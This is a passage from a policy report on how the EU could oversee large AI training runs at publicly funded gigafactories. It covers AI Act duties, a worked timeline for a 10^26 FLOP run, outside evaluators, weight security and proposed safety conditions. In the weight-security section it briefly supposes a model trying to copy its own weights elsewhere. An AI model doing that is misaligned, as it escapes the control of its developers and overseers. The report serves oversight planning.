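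Lawmakers have another opportunity in the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a regulation proposed in June to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industries. The Parliament and the Council can amend it before they adopt it.

### The British precedent

Britain has come closer to planning evaluation and compute together. When the government founded AISI, it promised the institute priority access to the public AI supercomputers it was building. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type as JUPITER's. One percent of its capacity for a year is about 480,000 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for nearly 2,500 days.

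This is a good precedent for reserving computing time for evaluators, but only for that. Priority access gives AISI computing power on Isambard-AI for its own research. It doesn't give AISI information about what others are training there, and the most capable models AISI tests come from private American data centres.

It is also unclear how much AISI's best-known tests relied on the public machines. AISI reported the cost of its GPT-6.2 Astra runs as a price for using the model, which suggests that the model ran on OpenAI's servers and AISI supplied the simulated network. An evaluator's own chips matter more for open-weight models, such as the one EUROPA will produce, because the evaluator can use them to remove the safeguards, retrain the model and examine its internals without asking the developer.

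### Joint planning or separate institutions

One reason to plan evaluation alongside the compute is that a test can take longer to build than a model takes to train. AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber range, whereas a large site could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than three months. If the AI Office hears about a run when public bodies allocate the chips, it has time to find specialists and prepare tests, but if it hears only when training is nearly over, it will have to use the tests it already has.

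The developer's own duty to notify the Commission already reduces this problem, which limits the extra benefit of a notice from the allocating body. That notice would still come earlier, give the Office a figure to compare with the developer's, and cover research laboratories that are exempt from the duty.

A public body has the most bargaining power before it awards computing time, so it can attach conditions most easily then. Once the gigafactory consortia have bid on fixed terms, procurement rules limit how far the buyer can change those terms. Conditions on developers are more flexible, because EuroHPC JU and the states can set them whenever they award computing hours.

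The best objection is that evaluation doesn't need a gigafactory. The AI Office could rent the few servers it needs from an ordinary cloud company or use an existing AI Factory. Moving unreleased weights to another building does create a second copy that could be stolen, but an evaluator could avoid this by working on the developer's own servers through a secure connection. For an open-weight model, the secrecy ends on the day of release anyway.

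To assess what a customer's model can do, the gigafactory's operator would need access to the customer's most valuable secrets, over which EuroHPC JU is promising customers exclusive control. The operator may also be a competitor, since it sells access to hosted models itself. A European company that feared inspection by the operator could rent chips from Amazon instead, and the public bodies would then learn nothing about its model.

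A supervisor that relied on the operator could face delays. The operator wants repeat business from large customers, so it has little reason to hurry an evaluation that might delay their releases. If the AI Office depended on the same site for its testing servers, a queue or breakdown there could also hold up its work.

The Commission's own position is already awkward. It sits on the EuroHPC JU governing board with 38 participating states and three private members, will have representatives on each Public Governance Body, and includes the AI Office. Officials who have spent years arguing for a European frontier model might not welcome colleagues who want to postpone its release. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened its work on safety.

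Most of the AI Office's work will also involve models trained outside the gigafactories. The strongest models on the European market are American, and their developers train them in private data centres. An evaluation team built around seven gigafactories would be in the wrong place for most of the models it had to test.

These are strong arguments for keeping testing independent of the operator, but they are much weaker as arguments against sharing dates and chip-hours. An operator can report that a customer has passed 7 million H100-hours without inspecting its code, and the AI Office can receive that number without depending on the operator for anything else. Such reports would raise some false alarms, because serving a popular chatbot can use as many hours as training a new model, but they would still give the Office a reason to ask the customer what the hours were used for.

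Poor coordination may also do little harm. The AI Office expects about 40 more posts in 2027, and the first gigafactories will probably open in late 2028 or early 2029. If the Office fills the posts with the right people, they will have more than a year to prepare, even if nobody coordinated the dates.

EUROPA leaves less time to plan an evaluation, because its consortium intends to publish a model in 2027 and will train it on machines that EuroHPC JU already runs. But the Commission selected the consortium and sits on EuroHPC JU's board. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it can ask its colleagues when the training run will start without needing a new law.

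## What oversight a 10^26 FLOP run would need, and by when

EU law already has rules for most stages of a 10^26 FLOP training run, from the first notice to incident reports years later. The main gap is just before release, because a consortium may publish its model's weights on the day it hands its safety report to the AI Office, and nobody can take published weights back. The Office would have to start recruiting by mid-2027 to be ready for such a run at a gigafactory that opens in late 2028.

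### The provider's duties

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties that the provider of a systemic-risk model has on top of the ordinary ones:

- test the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
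- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the deadlines in days and weeks that Article 55 lacks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties in some other adequate way. A new consortium would probably sign, because otherwise it would have to design its own way of complying and defend it to the Commission.

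Every signatory must examine four risks: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that its own model might pose.

### An example run

Suppose a publicly backed consortium can use all 40,000 H100-equivalents at a large gigafactory and plans to publish its model's weights. The site opens in December 2028, the latest possible date if EuroHPC JU signs the contract in June 2027. The dates below are invented, but the intervals between them follow the Act and the Code.

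| Step | Date in the example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies award the computing time | 3 July 2028 | No safety conditions in the tender |
| Consortium notifies the Commission | 17 July 2028 | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 |
| Consortium approves its safety framework | 14 August 2028 | Within four weeks of notification |
| AI Office receives the framework | 21 August 2028 | Within five business days of approval |
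| Training starts | 8 January 2029 | Tests at points set in the framework |
| Training ends | 22 March 2029 | – |
| Outside evaluators test the model | From 30 April to late May 2029 | At least 20 business days for most tests |
| Consortium publishes the weights | 2 July 2029 | Safety report due by this date |
| Last date for a delayed report | 23 July 2029 | 15 business days later |

The five weeks between the end of training and the outside tests are for safety training, which needs far fewer chips.

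### Award, notice and framework

The EU and the states first award about 70 million H100-hours, worth €175 million. They don't have to attach any safety condition or tell the AI Office, even though the project is easiest to change at this point, because nobody has used any of the hours.

The award gives the consortium a firm figure for its compute, so the two weeks for notification arguably start then. The consortium could argue that they start later, when it settles the training plan. The deadline for the safety framework depends on the notification date, so if the consortium notified in the week before training, the Office might not see the framework until the run was almost half finished.

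The framework sets out the consortium's rules for the model. For each of the four main risks, the consortium must define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A tier for biological weapons might be "can guide a novice through every step of producing a known pathogen". The consortium must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far.

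A new team can use *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for this. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. But a consortium of companies and universities would still have to decide who has the authority to stop the run. The Code requires clear responsibilities at each level of the organisation. One way to comply is to assign risk oversight to a board committee and risk monitoring to a senior manager who isn't also in charge of research or products. The consortium should agree on who will fill these roles before it applies for computing time.

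The consortium must also describe how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed. If a minister who funded the model pressed for an early release, the AI Office should be able to read about the minister's role. The Office receives the whole framework, but the consortium doesn't need its approval to start the run.

### Tests during training

During training, the consortium has to run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it chooses. It can define these points by time, compute or stage of development.

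At full speed, the training run would pass the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold after seven days. If the consortium tested the model then and each time its training compute doubled, the tests would fall on about 15 January, 23 January, 6 February and 8 March. If it first tested the model a month into training, the model would already have used four times the threshold compute.

The Code also allows a provider to continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for things its tests might have missed. But if the consortium still had to pay for 40,000 chips during a pause, at €2.50 per chip per hour, it would spend €2.4 million a day. A week's pause would cost €16.8 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a provider with little turnover.

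A safety pause could cost much less if the computing contract let the operator give the chips to other users during the pause and return the hours later. The tender's undivided-allocation clause leaves the operator and the public bodies to negotiate such arrangements.

### Protection of the weights

Until it publishes the weights, the consortium must protect them from theft by at least two kinds of attacker. One is a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good attack equipment already in place. The other is an insider, such as a dishonest employee or the model itself trying to copy its weights elsewhere. The consortium must also plan for foreign intelligence services if it expects them to be interested.

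The consortium must keep a register of every device that holds the model's weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and run background checks on people who could access them. It must also isolate the model from other systems and restrict physical access to the data centre.

However, the gigafactory's owner controls that building and employs the technicians who replace broken chips. The consortium needs a contract that extends the access rules and background checks to these technicians. EuroHPC JU requires better protection for sensitive workloads, but the consortium would have to make sure its run counts as one.

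A late European model might be exempt from the Code's security commitment, which doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But "inferior" is hard to apply when a model is worse at programming and better at biology, and the consortium can't make the comparison until it has tested its own model. It would be safer to protect the weights from the start and relax the protection later if the tests justify it.

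### The safety report and the outside evaluators

Before release, the consortium must complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the AI Office. In the report, it must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It must also include the results of every relevant test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Officials can use the samples to judge for themselves whether a low score meant the model lacked an ability or the test was badly set up.

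The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. This could rule out some obvious European candidates. Two Fraunhofer institutes, for example, couldn't serve as independent evaluators for EUROPA because they belong to it. The AI Office's own contractors might qualify, but if the same specialists worked for both the provider and the Office, the two sets of tests would hardly be independent of each other.

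One of the two exceptions to the outside-evaluator rule lets a provider skip outside testing if it has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff, so a first-time developer could plausibly use this exception.

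The other exception covers a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The consortium must also know enough about how the reference model works, and its own model must not score noticeably higher on relevant tests. A Chinese model that was stronger and already free to download would not qualify on those grounds alone. A 10^26 model from 2029 would almost certainly beat the open models of mid-2025, so the consortium would need a later reference model whose developer had reported to the Office.

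The difference from the security exemption makes sense. The existence of a better open model gives thieves less reason to steal a weaker one, even if nobody has checked the better model for dangers, but it doesn't show that either model is safe.

### Relief for small providers

A consortium that counts as a small provider would get only modestly lighter treatment. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can put less detail in their reports, make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. They must still meet the deadlines and follow the outside-evaluator rule, and they may not release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

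Some public projects won't qualify as small or medium-sized companies. The EU's usual definition requires fewer than 250 staff and excludes most firms in which public bodies hold at least 25 percent of the capital or votes, so a government-owned laboratory could be excluded however few people it employs.

### The decision to publish

The consortium decides for itself whether to release the model, according to the criteria in its framework. The AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models, and the consortium does not have to wait for the AI Office to reply.

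The Office might have very little time to object. It is entitled to the Model Report only once the model goes on the market. If it thinks the consortium is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report must explain why the consortium thinks the risks are acceptable, but the test results can come later. Allowing this delay is sensible for a model behind a web service, because the provider can still switch it off. If the weights are open, the provider can't recall them, so the test results could reach the Office three weeks too late to make a difference.

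In the example, the Office would have known about the run for a year and could have started its own evaluation. The amended law, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires it to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. Each member state has a representative on the Board, so the governments that paid for the model would hear about the evaluation and could comment on it.

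The amended Act also has an odd gap in the Commission's powers to order changes. Article 93 lets the Commission order providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could make the consortium reduce a risk only if an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern. It could also restrict the model's release, withdraw it or recall it, and the text attaches no such condition to those powers. A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure of this kind, though the Commission can act faster in an emergency.

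The consortium could gain time by releasing the model in stages, as the Code suggests. It could first offer the model through a web service to a limited group of users, watch how they use it, and publish the weights a few months later. A project with a duty to publish would still meet it, unless its funding agreement set too early a date.

### Fines and recall after publication

The maximum fine for a publicly backed consortium, normally €15 million, is about 9 percent of the run's cost. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the fine must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel it.

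A fine of €15 million could ruin a small company, so it may deter one. It works less well against a project company that has spent its grant and owns almost nothing. A publicly owned laboratory would probably pay the fine out of next year's public funding, in which case the cost would fall on the taxpayers who had already funded the model. A ban on future computing awards would hurt a publicly funded developer more, because it couldn't train another large model without them.

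A recall could still do some good. The consortium could delete the weights from its own pages and ask platforms and cloud companies to remove their copies. Hospitals, banks and ministries would probably stop using the model. Criminals would keep their copies, so the recall would mainly affect law-abiding users.

Both sanctions may still affect how careful a developer is before release. But neither can do much about a dangerous open model once it is released, so most of the useful oversight has to happen before 2 July 2029.

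### Incidents after release

After publication, the consortium must report serious incidents that its model directly or indirectly helped to cause. The time limit depends on the harm.

| Harm | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

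The days count from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The provider of a web service can search its records to see what a user asked the model to do, but the publisher of open weights has no such records. If somebody used a modified copy to attack a power company, the consortium might hear about it from the police months later, or might never find out. It can watch public forums and collections of malicious software for signs of its model, as the Code suggests, but it would miss most private use.

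Someone would also have to be available to answer questions about the model after the project ends. Many public research projects last only a few years, but the Code requires the consortium to keep its documents for at least ten years after release, so until at least 2039. A team of five at €120,000 each a year would cost €6 million over ten years, about 3 percent of the cost of the run. The funders should require a permanent organisation to take on this work before they award the computing time.

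### Working back from December 2028

The next table shows when preparations must start, assuming nine months to recruit a specialist and three more for that person to settle in, nine months for a public tender, and 15 months to fit out and approve a secure facility.

| What must be ready | Needed by | Lead time | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at the AI Office for each main risk | July 2028 | 12 months | July 2027 |
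| Contracts with outside experts | July 2028 | 9 months | October 2027 |
| Isolated network and secure rooms | January 2029 | 15 months | October 2027 |
| Safety conditions for the computing award | July 2028 | 6 months | January 2028 |
| New private tests, such as a cyber range | April 2029 | 9 months | July 2028 |
| The consortium's outside evaluators | April 2029 | 4 months | December 2028 |

The AI Office needs specialists first because somebody has to read the notification and framework in the summer of 2028. The 40 or so posts the Commission expects in 2027 could meet this need if enough of them go to people who can test models. The EU's 2028 budget has to fund any further posts that year, and the Commission would normally propose that budget around June 2027.

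Some of the outside contracts already exist. The Office should check whether they run until mid-2029 and cover a model whose weights will be public. If they don't, it would have to open a new tender by October 2027, a little over a year before the machines start.

The AI Office should hire early and leave the newest tests until the last nine months. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest cyber range the first time AISI used that range. A range that the Office built in 2027 might therefore be useless by 2029, but experienced people would still know how to build the next one.

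The gigafactory may open late, or have no customer for a 10^26 FLOP run until it reaches full size. Most of this preparation would still be useful, because the same staff could test American models in the same rooms.

### The AI Factories will come first

The AI Act places the same duties on the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as on the provider of one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The EU could first have to apply those duties to a model trained on an existing public supercomputer in 2027, when the EUROPA consortium releases its model. The consortium's computing award could put the model on either side of the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

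Suppose the model passes it and the consortium wants to publish on 30 June 2027. To leave four weeks for fixing problems and finishing the report, the outside tests must start in early May and end by 2 June. With six weeks to agree terms and set up access, the consortium would have to choose its evaluators by late March. A 20-business-day public call would have to open in late February, less than three months from now. If the release slips to December, all these dates become six months later.

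The AI Office would have to evaluate the model largely with its current staff and contractors, since many of its new hires may not have started. The evaluation could be useful practice, because the Office would learn how long each step takes. EUROPA's model will probably be weaker than the best open models, so mistakes in testing it should do less harm than they would with a stronger model.

EFAI, the planned public laboratory, could soon become a second case. It expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027. If it gets the reported 100 million GPU hours a year on chips like JUPITER's, a 10^25 FLOP run would use only about 7 percent of a year's hours.

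### Safety conditions in computing awards

The public bodies that award computing time could attach conditions to it without changing the AI Act. Four would close most of the gaps in the example:

- The awarding body tells the AI Office about any planned run above 10^25 FLOP.
- Outside evaluators test the model even if the research exclusion applies.
- The developer waits 30 business days between delivering a full report and publishing the weights.
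- A developer that pauses for safety reasons keeps its unused hours.

Public bodies could enforce these requirements by releasing the computing hours in stages. If they held back the last 10 million hours until the developer had delivered its framework and early test results, they would be withholding €25 million of computing, more than the largest likely fine.

The best objection is that these conditions would apply only to publicly backed Europeans, not to their American and Chinese competitors. Delay also costs money. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival who started six weeks later could reach the same performance with about 11 percent less compute, which is worth nearly €20 million on a €175 million run. The conditions would also duplicate some work, because the Code already requires most of the documents.

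A six-week delay is reasonable when the developer would be getting €175 million of computing from the public. The conditions can reuse the Code's documents, so the waiting period would be the only large extra burden. Of all the proposals here, this one gives the most protection relative to the burden it imposes.

### Operator reports of large runs

A second proposal would require gigafactory operators to tell the AI Office when a customer has used 7 million H100-hours in a year, roughly enough for a 10^25 FLOP run. Operators already track hours for billing, so the extra cost would be small. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents supplies about 350 million hours a year, so it would have at most 50 customers to report each year.

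This would add almost nothing for a publicly awarded run, because the public bodies already know the hours. It would help with commercial tenants, but a tenant could avoid attention by splitting its work between two sites or renting from an ordinary data centre. Companies also guard figures on their computing use, because these give rivals clues about their next product.

A rule that applied only to gigafactories would push secretive customers elsewhere. Extending it to every large data centre in the EU, perhaps through the Cloud and AI Development Act, would make it harder to avoid. But lawmakers would then have to justify the burden on many companies that never train a model, and the rule still wouldn't cover the American sites where developers train the strongest models.

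### Reserved time for evaluators

Evaluators could also have a guaranteed share of the public computing time. A substantial round of tests would cost less than €500,000, and a bigger experiment, in which many copies of the model worked together on 1,000 chips for two weeks, would cost another €840,000.

The AI Office could have priority access to shared chips instead of reserved machines, which would stand idle between large runs and might be unnecessary if the Office can rent chips whenever it needs them. Scientists and start-ups would normally use the shared chips, and the Office could claim them at, say, 48 hours' notice when a model was ready. This would inconvenience other users only slightly, but the Office should keep a contract with another cloud provider in reserve.

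### An EU AI security institute

An EU institute for AI security would be a technical body like Britain's AISI, separate from the officials who enforce the law. It could offer scientists a career in testing models, build up secret test material over many years and exchange it with similar institutes abroad. If its budget matched AISI's, at about €75 million a year, it would cost about €375 million over five years, compared with the up to €5 billion the EU could spend on the gigafactories over both phases.

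A new institute would take time to set up. The regulation creating the EU's cybersecurity competence centre in Bucharest took more than two and a half years, from the Commission's proposal in 2018 to the final text in 2021. At that pace, an institute proposed in early 2027 would not legally exist until late 2029, after the example run had ended. It would also compete with the AI Office for the same few specialists. The Commission holds the enforcement powers, so the institute and the AI Office would need clear rules on who tests what.

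Lawmakers could avoid the delay by building up the team inside the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre now and making it independent later. The team would need a protected budget from the start, because its specialists could otherwise end up doing general enforcement work.

Independence would also help with a conflict of interest at the Commission. According to *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the Commission chose EUROPA to help strengthen Europe's capacity for advanced AI, and it alone can enforce the Act's rules for such models. Officials who delayed the release would be holding up their own institution's flagship project. If there were a reason to delay, an outside body with the right to publish its findings would make it harder to ignore.

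### Resident evaluators

Outside evaluators could also work inside the consortium for the whole project, much as financial regulators station examiners inside large banks. They would need nearly the same access as the consortium's staff, and the right to report their findings without its approval.

In the example run, residents could check the model each time its compute doubled, attend the meetings where engineers discussed strange results, and notice if the team dropped a test that was going badly. Visitors at the end of a project can't do any of this. Six residents at €150,000 each would cost €900,000 a year, about half a percent of the cost of the run. A public consortium with open weights would also have fewer commercial secrets to protect from residents than a private developer would.

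Bank supervision, the precedent for this arrangement, also provides the strongest objection to it. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision at its request and found signs that examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. Evaluators who share an office with engineers for a year may come to share their confidence, and they need the engineers' goodwill to learn anything useful. The pool of experienced evaluators is also small, and six is a lot to assign to a single model.

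A European version could reduce the first problem by having the public funder choose and pay the residents, and moving them to another project after a year. They should report directly to the AI Office, and a separate team should run the final tests before release. The shortage of people is harder to fix. For a model well behind the best open ones, two residents would probably be enough, leaving the other four to work on stronger models.
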